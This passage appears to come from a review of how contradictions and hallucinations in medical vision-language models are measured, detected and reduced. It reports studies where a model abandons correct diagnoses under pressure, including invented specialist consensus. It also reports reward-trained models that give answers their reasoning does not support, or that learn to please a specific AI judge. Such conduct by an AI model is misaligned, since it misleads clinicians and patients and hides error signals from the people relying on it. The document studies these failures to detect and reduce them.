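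Sadanandan and Behzadan checked their results by replacing radiographs with black images or with random radiographs from other patients. Black images left 97 to 100 percent of the "dangerous" answers unchanged. Random radiographs left 78 to 97 percent of them unchanged, compared with 26 to 77 percent of the "ideal" answers. These checks support the classification, but a random radiograph often shows the same finding as the original, in which case the answer should stay the same. Using an image with the opposite label avoids this problem.

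None of these tests directly shows how the model arrived at its answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point about comparing answers with and without the image, and treats the result only as an indirect sign of whether the model used the image. The evidence is strongest when several such tests agree and the model often fails to correct its wrong guesses.

### Challenging the answer

A clinician might challenge a model's answer to judge it, expecting the model to hold more firmly to a diagnosis based on a real image. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in October 2026 with 60 questions from the Italian State Examination for physicians. A leading commercial model answered each question once with the real image and once with a blank white image of the same size.

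The researchers then challenged each answer up to ten times, either by asking the model whether it was sure or by claiming that three specialists had agreed on a specific alternative answer. The table shows how often the model changed its answer after the first challenge.

| Challenge | Real image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

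If a lack of visual evidence made answers easier to overturn, the model would give in more often with the blank image. When the researchers simply expressed doubt, it gave in less often with the blank image, although the difference could be due to chance. When they cited an invented specialists' opinion, the model gave in so often that there was little room for a difference. A second company's model, tested on 38 of the questions, gave in much less often, but again at similar rates with the real image (34.2 percent) and the blank one (36.8 percent).

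The study is less conclusive than it seems, because most of the questions did not require the image. In earlier runs, the main model had answered 38 of the 60 correctly with or without it, evidently from the written case description. It got only four questions right with the image and wrong without it. The comparison is therefore mostly between answers with two sources of evidence and answers with one. On the four questions that did need the image, the model always gave up its correct answer at the first challenge, whatever the type of challenge.

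Challenging the model also made its answers less accurate. Among the 38 questions it could answer either way, 100 answers had changed by the tenth challenge, and 99 of those changes were from correct to wrong. The model identified the image as blank on 35 of the 60 questions but still gave a confident answer to 29 of them.

These results also suggest that if a tester asks linked questions in the same conversation as the diagnosis, a phrase that implies doubt could by itself cause a contradiction. Neutral wording reduces this risk, and separate sessions avoid it.

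### Using contradictions to detect hallucinations

If a contradiction is treated as a warning that the diagnosis is wrong, it flags 10 of the 25 wrong diagnoses (40 percent) in the 100 photographs. It also flags 15 of the 75 correct diagnoses (20 percent), because in those cases the exudate answer was wrong. A system that withheld all 25 flagged diagnoses would therefore lose 15 correct ones.

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. For the 100 photographs, the AUROC is 60 percent, where 50 percent is no better than guessing.

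Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *UHP Detection*, an August 2026 paper, get more information from consistency by combining many comparisons. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question about an image, such as "Is there a cat in the image?"
2. A language model turns the question into a statement and its negation: "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image."
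3. The vision-language model judges both statements true or false on ten slightly altered copies of the image. It also judges four rewordings of each statement on the original image.
4. A small classifier receives 14 numbers that describe how well these judgments agree with one another and with the first answer, and predicts whether the first answer is wrong.

A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so the negation works like a linked question with an exact rule. The other comparisons measure stability.

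The researchers tested the method on AMBER and PhD, two benchmarks of everyday images. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best of 12 existing methods, some of which use the model's internal probabilities.

| Model | AMBER: new method | AMBER: best existing | PhD: new method | PhD: best existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 78.0% | 68.0% | 60.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.5% | 76.1% | 79.1% | 74.5% |
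| InternVL-4B | 81.3% | 70.5% | 72.3% | 69.0% |

The method did better in five of the six comparisons. For InstructBLIP on PhD, several simpler methods outperformed it. Each test set had only about 400 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The classifier also needs labeled training examples, and it did not always transfer well between datasets. For Qwen2.5-VL on PhD, the AUROC fell from 79.1 to 67.8 percent when the researchers trained the classifier on AMBER instead. Switching to medical images could be an even larger change, so a hospital would need to train and test the classifier on its own type of image.

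Testing a statement together with its negation can reveal errors that rewording alone misses. InstructBLIP sometimes gave a wrong answer and kept it through every rewording, but did not reliably reject the negation. The classifier could learn to recognize this pattern. But if the model also rejects the negation every time, the wrong answer produces the same 14 numbers as a correct and stable one, so the classifier cannot tell them apart.

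### Covering the evidence for a claim

*Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, June 2026) tries to catch stable hallucinations by changing the image instead of the question. The researchers extract each finding that a model reports as present, use a second model to locate it in the image, black out that area and run the first model again. If the first model still reports the finding, they conclude that the claim did not depend on the visible evidence.

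The researchers tested four models on two sets of radiology reports and two sets of medical questions. They compared their method with three others, including *RadFlag*, that look for variation among repeated replies. Their method had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 comparisons, and its average lead over the best alternative was about three percentage points. The scores were modest, at 50 to 65 percent on reports and 66 to 77 percent on questions. An automated system labeled which statements were hallucinations, so its errors also affect the scores.

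On reports from the American radiograph collection, 77.5 percent of the statements that the method flagged were hallucinations, but it found only 50.5 percent of all hallucinations. It misses some because it tests only findings that the model reports as present and that the second model can locate. It therefore does not test a false "no pneumothorax", and it will have trouble with a disease that affects the whole image.

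Covering the area also cannot expose a misreading of the image. Suppose a model mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. If the tester covers the fold, the model stops reporting a pneumothorax, which correctly suggests that the claim depended on the image, but the claim was still false. The method has a separate text check for such cases. Zhou and colleagues describe this check both as factual correctness and as textual consistency. The difference matters because checking factual correctness normally requires a reference label, which a clinician does not have for a new patient.

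The method also counts a correct finding as a hallucination if the model still reports it after the tester covers the part of the image that shows it. The model may have guessed, but it may also have used evidence elsewhere in the image. For example, an enlarged heart and fluid at the base of the lungs can both point to heart failure, so covering one may not change the diagnosis. Under the definition used here, a true statement that the image supports is not a hallucination, even if the model did not rely on the image to make it.

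### Errors that repeat

Studies of text-only models show that how well a method detects wrong answers depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions, repeating each one 15 times with random sampling, and separated wrong answers that stayed the same every time from those that varied. They then tested semantic entropy, a common detection method that measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, its AUROC was 88 percent when the wrong answers varied and 46 percent when they did not, which is slightly worse than guessing.

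Larger models gave fewer wrong answers that varied, but about as many wrong answers that stayed the same, or slightly more. If this also holds for medical vision-language models, repeating questions will catch a smaller share of their errors as the models improve. This is a guess, because Tan and colleagues did not test any models with images.

The mix of persistent and changing errors also differs between sets of questions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the format of multiple-choice prompts for 16 older language models. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, several models changed more than half of their answers, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, those models changed only about a fifth of their answers, and most of the errors were persistent. A detector based on consistency could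 therefore do well on one set of questions and poorly on another, even if the model is equally accurate on both. Its developers should report how often it detects errors that stay the same under repetition, as well as its overall score.

A second model can help with persistent errors, as it did in the eye chart study. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. The overlap may be greater for medical models that share an image encoder or training data, so a tester should measure it on labeled images before treating their agreement as evidence that they are right.

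## Reducing contradictions without hiding errors

A developer can reduce contradictions by training the model differently or by having it revise its answers before the user sees them. Either method can make two conflicting answers agree by correcting the wrong one or by changing the right one to match it. In the second case, both answers are wrong, and there is no longer a contradiction to indicate the error.

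In the example with 100 retinal photographs, the model contradicted itself on 25. Only the diagnosis was right on 15 of them, and only the exudate answer was right on the other 10. The table shows three ways to remove all 25 contradictions.

| Repair | Contradictions | Both answers right | Both answers wrong | Diagnosis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 60 | 15 | 75% |
| Change whichever answer is wrong | 0 | 85 | 15 | 85% |
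| Change the exudate answer to fit the diagnosis | 0 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Change the diagnosis to fit the exudate answer | 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |

Joint accuracy, the share of images with both answers right, rises in every case, even in the last row, where the diagnoses get worse and twice as many images have two wrong answers that agree. The contradiction rate and joint accuracy are therefore not enough to judge a repair. The developer also needs the accuracy of each answer and the share of images on which both are wrong, before and after the change.

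### Penalizing wrong linked answers during training

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on a training example, and training adjusts the model to lower it. In their 2022 study of macular edema, Tascon-Morales and colleagues used a standard loss, H = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. H is about 0.11 if p is 90 percent and 1.61 if p is 20 percent. They then added a penalty for each pair of a grade question and a linked question about the same image:

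penalty = H(linked) × max(0, γ − H(grade))

They set γ to 1 in their main experiment. The penalty works as follows:

1. The model answers both questions, and the program calculates H for each from the reference labels.
2. If the correct grade has a probability below about 37 percent, H(grade) is greater than 1 and the penalty is zero.
3. Otherwise, the penalty increases with the model's confidence in the correct grade and with its error on the linked question.
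4. The program multiplies the average penalty by 0.5 and adds it to the ordinary loss.

For example, if a model assigns a probability of 90 percent to the correct grade but only 20 percent to the correct linked answer, the penalty is 1.61 × (1 − 0.11), or about 1.4. If the probability of the correct linked answer rises to 90 percent, the penalty falls to about 0.09.

Because the penalty uses reference labels, it pushes the linked answer toward the correct answer, not just toward agreement. But it has no effect when the model is confident in a wrong grade, so it would not directly address the 10 photographs on which only the exudate answer was right. The penalty also shrinks if the model becomes less sure of a correct grade, although the ordinary loss counteracts this.

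The table shows percentages averaged over ten networks trained with the penalty and ten trained without it.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 81.46 | 83.49 |
| Accuracy, grade | 80.23 | 80.69 |
| Accuracy, exudates in the image | 83.13 | 84.96 |
| Accuracy, exudates in the macula | 87.18 | 87.18 |
| Accuracy, exudates in a region | 80.58 | 83.16 |
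| C1 (linked answers right when the grade is right) | 89.21 | 94.20 |
| C2 (grades right when all linked answers are right) | 96.92 | 98.12 |

Almost all the answers that the penalty corrected were answers to linked questions. The test set had only about 131 grade questions, so the 0.46-point improvement in grade accuracy is less than one additional correct grade per network. Tascon-Morales and colleagues also tried 12 combinations of γ and the penalty's weight. C1 rose with all 12, but grade accuracy fell slightly with five.

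Accuracy on the macula question did not change. If the macula answers helped raise C1, they did so mainly because their errors shifted to images with a wrong grade, where C1 does not count them. Reporting C1 separately for each type of linked question would show whether this happened.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the small network predated chat-based vision-language models. The penalty could still be applied to a current model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", but its effect would have to be tested again.

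### Training on reworded questions

Training can also target answers that change when a question is reworded. *Knowing or Guessing?* (2025) did this with RoMed, its set of reworded medical questions. Three AI models together varied each question's individual words, sentence structure and overall phrasing. The training combined two losses.

The first method, which the paper calls "consistency learning", applies the ordinary loss to the original question and its three rewordings, all with the correct answer. Despite its name, it does not compare the model's answers with each other. The second, called contrastive learning, makes the model's internal representations of the four versions more similar to each other and less similar to those of unrelated questions.

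For one version of LLaVA-Med, accuracy on reworded yes-or-no questions rose from 63.9 to 81.4 percent on radiology images and from 64.1 to 82.8 percent on pathology images. On the radiology questions, consistency learning alone reached 65.0 percent and contrastive learning alone reached 74.6 percent. The small gain from consistency learning fits another finding in the paper, that ordinary training on the same rewordings barely improved robustness.

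The higher accuracy shows that the method corrected many answers and did not just make them uniform. The paper's stability scores are harder to interpret. The mean absolute deviation within each group of rewordings fell by 18 to 28 percent. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, this deviation cannot exceed 50 percent. Several of the published values do, so the scoring must have worked differently. A group of answers that are all wrong would also have a deviation of zero, just like a group that are all right. It would be simpler to report the share of groups with all answers right, all wrong and mixed.

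*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (March 2026) shows that training a model only for agreement can make it less accurate. The researchers first trained MedGemma-4B only to give the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" to a question and its rewording. The model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which met the training goal almost perfectly but reduced accuracy to chance.

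The researchers then added a loss that penalizes wrong answers, gave it equal weight, and trained the model on 500 pairs of questions. This training changed about 0.1 percent of the model's parameters, in 5 of its 34 layers, and left the image encoder unchanged. It reduced flips from 14.6 to 4.4 percent, the drop mentioned earlier. Accuracy on the same 158 questions fell from 84.2 to 82.3 percent, a net loss of three correct answers, which could be due to chance.

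The model's confidence also became less sensitive to wording. Before training, it gave a confident "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" and a slight "no" to "Is pleural fluid present?" for the same radiograph. The average change in the log odds of "yes" between phrasings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. On a collection of 250 Spanish radiographs not used in training, the flip rate fell from 13.6 to 7.8 percent and accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.4 percent.

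The combined loss made answers more stable with little change in accuracy, but it is still unclear whether the stability comes from reading the image. In the tests by Sadanandan and Behzadan described earlier, a similar adaptation of the same five layers more than doubled the share of "dangerous" answers on American radiographs. Anyone who trains for stability should therefore run the opposite-label image test both before and after training. If the improvement comes from reading the image, the model should be no less likely than before training to change its answer when the finding changes.

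### Rewarding answers that follow from the reasoning

Reinforcement learning usually improves a model's reasoning by having it write several replies to each question, scoring them and making the higher-scoring replies more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a reply with the correct answer gets full marks even when its reasoning points to a different one.

In *Act as you think*, a paper for the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Jiang, Wang and colleagues studied how rewarding a model for accuracy affects its answers to medical questions. As the accuracy reward rose during training, the model's answers disagreed more often with its own reasoning, and the model relied less on the image. The problem was worst for types of image the original model understood poorly, such as retinal photographs and ultrasound.

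In an experiment on mathematical and general questions with images, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found that rewarding accuracy alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 49.0 to 53.6 percent. The share of answers that were both right and supported by the reasoning barely moved, from 47.3 to 47.4 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from right answers with inconsistent reasoning, which rose from 1.7 to 6.2 percent of all answers.

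To counter this, Jiang and colleagues gave each reply up to three rewards:

- 0.8 if the final answer is correct
- 0.1 if GPT-4o judges that the answer follows from the reasoning
- 0.1 if the answer is correct and the model is doing much better on clear images than on blurred ones in the same batch of training examples

The second reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Although small, it can matter for wrong answers because the training method compares each reply with others to the same question. The method subtracts the average reward of a group of eight replies and divides by the standard deviation. If all eight answers are wrong and four follow from their reasoning, those four get a reward of 0.1 and an adjusted score of +1, while the other four get a reward of 0 and a score of −1. The adjusted scores would be the same if four replies earned 0.8 for a correct answer and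 the other four earned nothing. The training therefore pushes the model toward coherent wrong answers in the first group as strongly as toward correct answers in the second.

To limit this problem, the researchers kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in one to nine of ten attempts. Even so, a model that answers a question correctly one time in ten has a 43 percent chance of giving eight wrong answers in a row.

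The consistency reward seems to have helped. Adding it to the accuracy reward raised accuracy on five benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points. The weighting mattered, because giving all three rewards equal weight made the model less accurate on all six benchmarks than rewarding accuracy alone. Rewarding reasoning that a judge considered medically correct also worked poorly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the judge's unreliable assessments.

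These results show that the training corrected some answers. But the comparisons report only accuracy, so they do not show how much less often the trained models contradicted their reasoning. Measuring that would require a judge other than GPT-4o, which gave the reward, because the models may have learned to write explanations that GPT-4o in particular accepts.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, an August 2026 paper, used a reward that depends on the answer being right. MIRA is a medical model based on Qwen3-VL-8B that can zoom in on an image, take measurements and search for information before it answers. Its reward is:

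reward = correct × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Here "correct" is 0 or 1, and "format" is 1 if the reply has the required layout. A fixed panel of AI judges scores "consistency" from 0 to 1 by checking whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the answer fits the preceding reasoning. A correct reply in the right format earns 2 points if it is fully consistent and 1.5 if it is not. A wrong reply earns 0.5 whether or not it is consistent, so the model gains nothing by defending a wrong answer coherently.

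The consistency reward made little difference to average accuracy over nine benchmarks, which was 62.58 percent without it and 62.69 percent with it. Accuracy rose on four benchmarks, by as much as 5.2 points, and fell on five, by as much as 2.7. Wang and colleagues report that the consistency reward increased during training, but their benchmark comparison does not include a separate consistency score.

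*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) also ties its consistency reward to correctness. It reorders the options in multiple-choice questions and checks whether the model's original reasoning leads to the same answer. This raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on math questions, compared with rewarding accuracy alone.

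A contradiction in a wrong reply can warn the user. Rewarding consistency in all replies gives the model a direct incentive to remove that warning, so another advantage of rewarding it only when the answer is correct is that it avoids this incentive. The drawback is that training needs a reference label for every question.

In *CORA*, a study using everyday images and puzzles, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined replies whose reasoning and final answer disagreed. The final answer was right more often than the one the reasoning implied. Forcing the answer to follow the reasoning in those cases would therefore have removed the contradiction but made the model less accurate.

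Cao and colleagues trained models with a separate consistency reward that did not depend on correctness. On one set of puzzles, Qwen2-VL-7B's inconsistency fell from 16.5 to 5.3 percent, while its accuracy stayed at 26.7 percent. After training, at least 68 percent of its replies combined a wrong answer with reasoning that supported it. Accuracy and consistency improved together in other tests, but this example shows that contradictions can fall sharply without any reduction in wrong answers.

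Zhang and colleagues trained the pathology model ASPECT with one reward for correct answers and another for answers that agreed with the model's own cell counts. A wrong answer still earned the second reward if it fit the counts. They also measured counting errors within correct replies, a score they call RAWR ("right answer, wrong reason"). RAWR was 85 percent for the model they started from, 68 percent for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 49 percent for the final version of ASPECT. Such a score is useful because it compares the model's evidence with a reference, while a consistency score measures only whether the answer fits the evidence the model reported.

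### Revising the answer before the user sees it

A repair at the time of use needs no training and no reference labels. Liu and colleagues developed one alongside EndoCA, their endoscopy benchmark. It has five steps:

1. The model answers the main question.
2. It answers each linked question about the same image separately.
3. A program lists the linked questions with the model's answers.
4. The model receives the image, the main question, its first answer and this list, and writes a revised main answer.
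5. The model judges whether the revised answer is consistent with the list. If it is not, the model abstains.

The researchers tested this on four models with EndoCA's main suite. As a control, they also had the models revise their answers and decide whether to abstain without seeing the linked answers. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | First answer | Revised without linked answers | Revised with linked answers |
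|---|---|---|---|
| Main accuracy | 63.3% | 60.6% | 62.2% |
| Joint accuracy | 45.5% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
| Inconsistency | 27.4% | 28.2% | 17.1% |
| Questions answered when the model can abstain | 100% | 84.5% | 75.9% |
| Main accuracy on those questions | 63.3% | 66.8% | 71.0% |

In the control, simply asking a model to reconsider lowered main accuracy by 2.7 points and slightly increased inconsistency. The reduction in inconsistency came from giving the model its linked answers.

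But the reduction did not come mainly from correcting errors. The method changes only the main answers, so the published figures show where the changes occurred. Out of every 100 main questions, the number with a right main answer and all linked answers right rose by 5.4. The number with a right main answer and at least one wrong linked answer fell by 6.5, from 17.8 to 11.3. On balance, revision corrected main answers when all the linked answers were right and made them wrong when a linked answer was wrong. Slightly fewer main answers were right overall, even though joint accuracy and inconsistency both improved.

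If revision mostly makes the main answer follow the linked ones, it should help most when the linked answers are accurate. The four models fit this pattern.

| Model | Accuracy of linked answers | Change in main accuracy | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B-FT | 73.0% | +1.5 points | −9.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.3% | −0.4 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-FT | 59.3% | −2.5 points | −6.6 points |
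| Lingshu-7B | 53.7% | −3.2 points | −15.5 points |

Lingshu-7B had the largest drop in inconsistency and also the largest loss of accuracy. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could first measure the accuracy of the linked answers on labeled images and use revision only if those answers are more accurate than the main answer.

Revising a diagnosis to remove a contradiction can correct an error or introduce one. Suppose a model grades a retina as 0 (no disease) but reports exudates in the macula, and revision changes the grade to 2. This corrects the grade if the exudates are real. If the model mistook a reflection for an exudate, both answers now wrongly indicate disease in a healthy patient.

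Abstention is more promising because the model does not have to decide which answer is wrong. The models answered about 76 of every 100 questions. If the answers they gave were the same revised answers as before, the 24 they withheld included about 16 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Compared with the first answers, wrong answers reaching the user would fall from about 37 per 100 to 21, and right ones from 63 to about 54.

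The linked answers seem to have improved decisions about which answers to withhold. Compared with the control, the models withheld about nine more answers per 100, and roughly six of those nine were wrong. A stricter test would compare the two methods at the same abstention rate, and with a system that abstains whenever the model's confidence is low. Coverage, the share of cases answered, ranged from 95.7 percent for the adapted MedGemma to 58.9 percent for Lingshu-7B, so a hospital would need to decide how many unanswered cases it could review.

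The order of the steps may also hide useful warnings. Because revision comes before the consistency check, a main answer that the model has changed to match a wrong linked answer will probably pass. Checking the first answer instead would catch the original conflict, but the model would abstain more often. Liu and colleagues did not test this version.

The method also needs suitable linked questions for every main question, and a main question with two linked questions requires five requests to the model instead of one.

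Whatever the method, the software should keep the first diagnosis and the original linked answers and show the clinician when the diagnosis and answers disagreed. If it displays only the revised answer, the clinician loses that warning.
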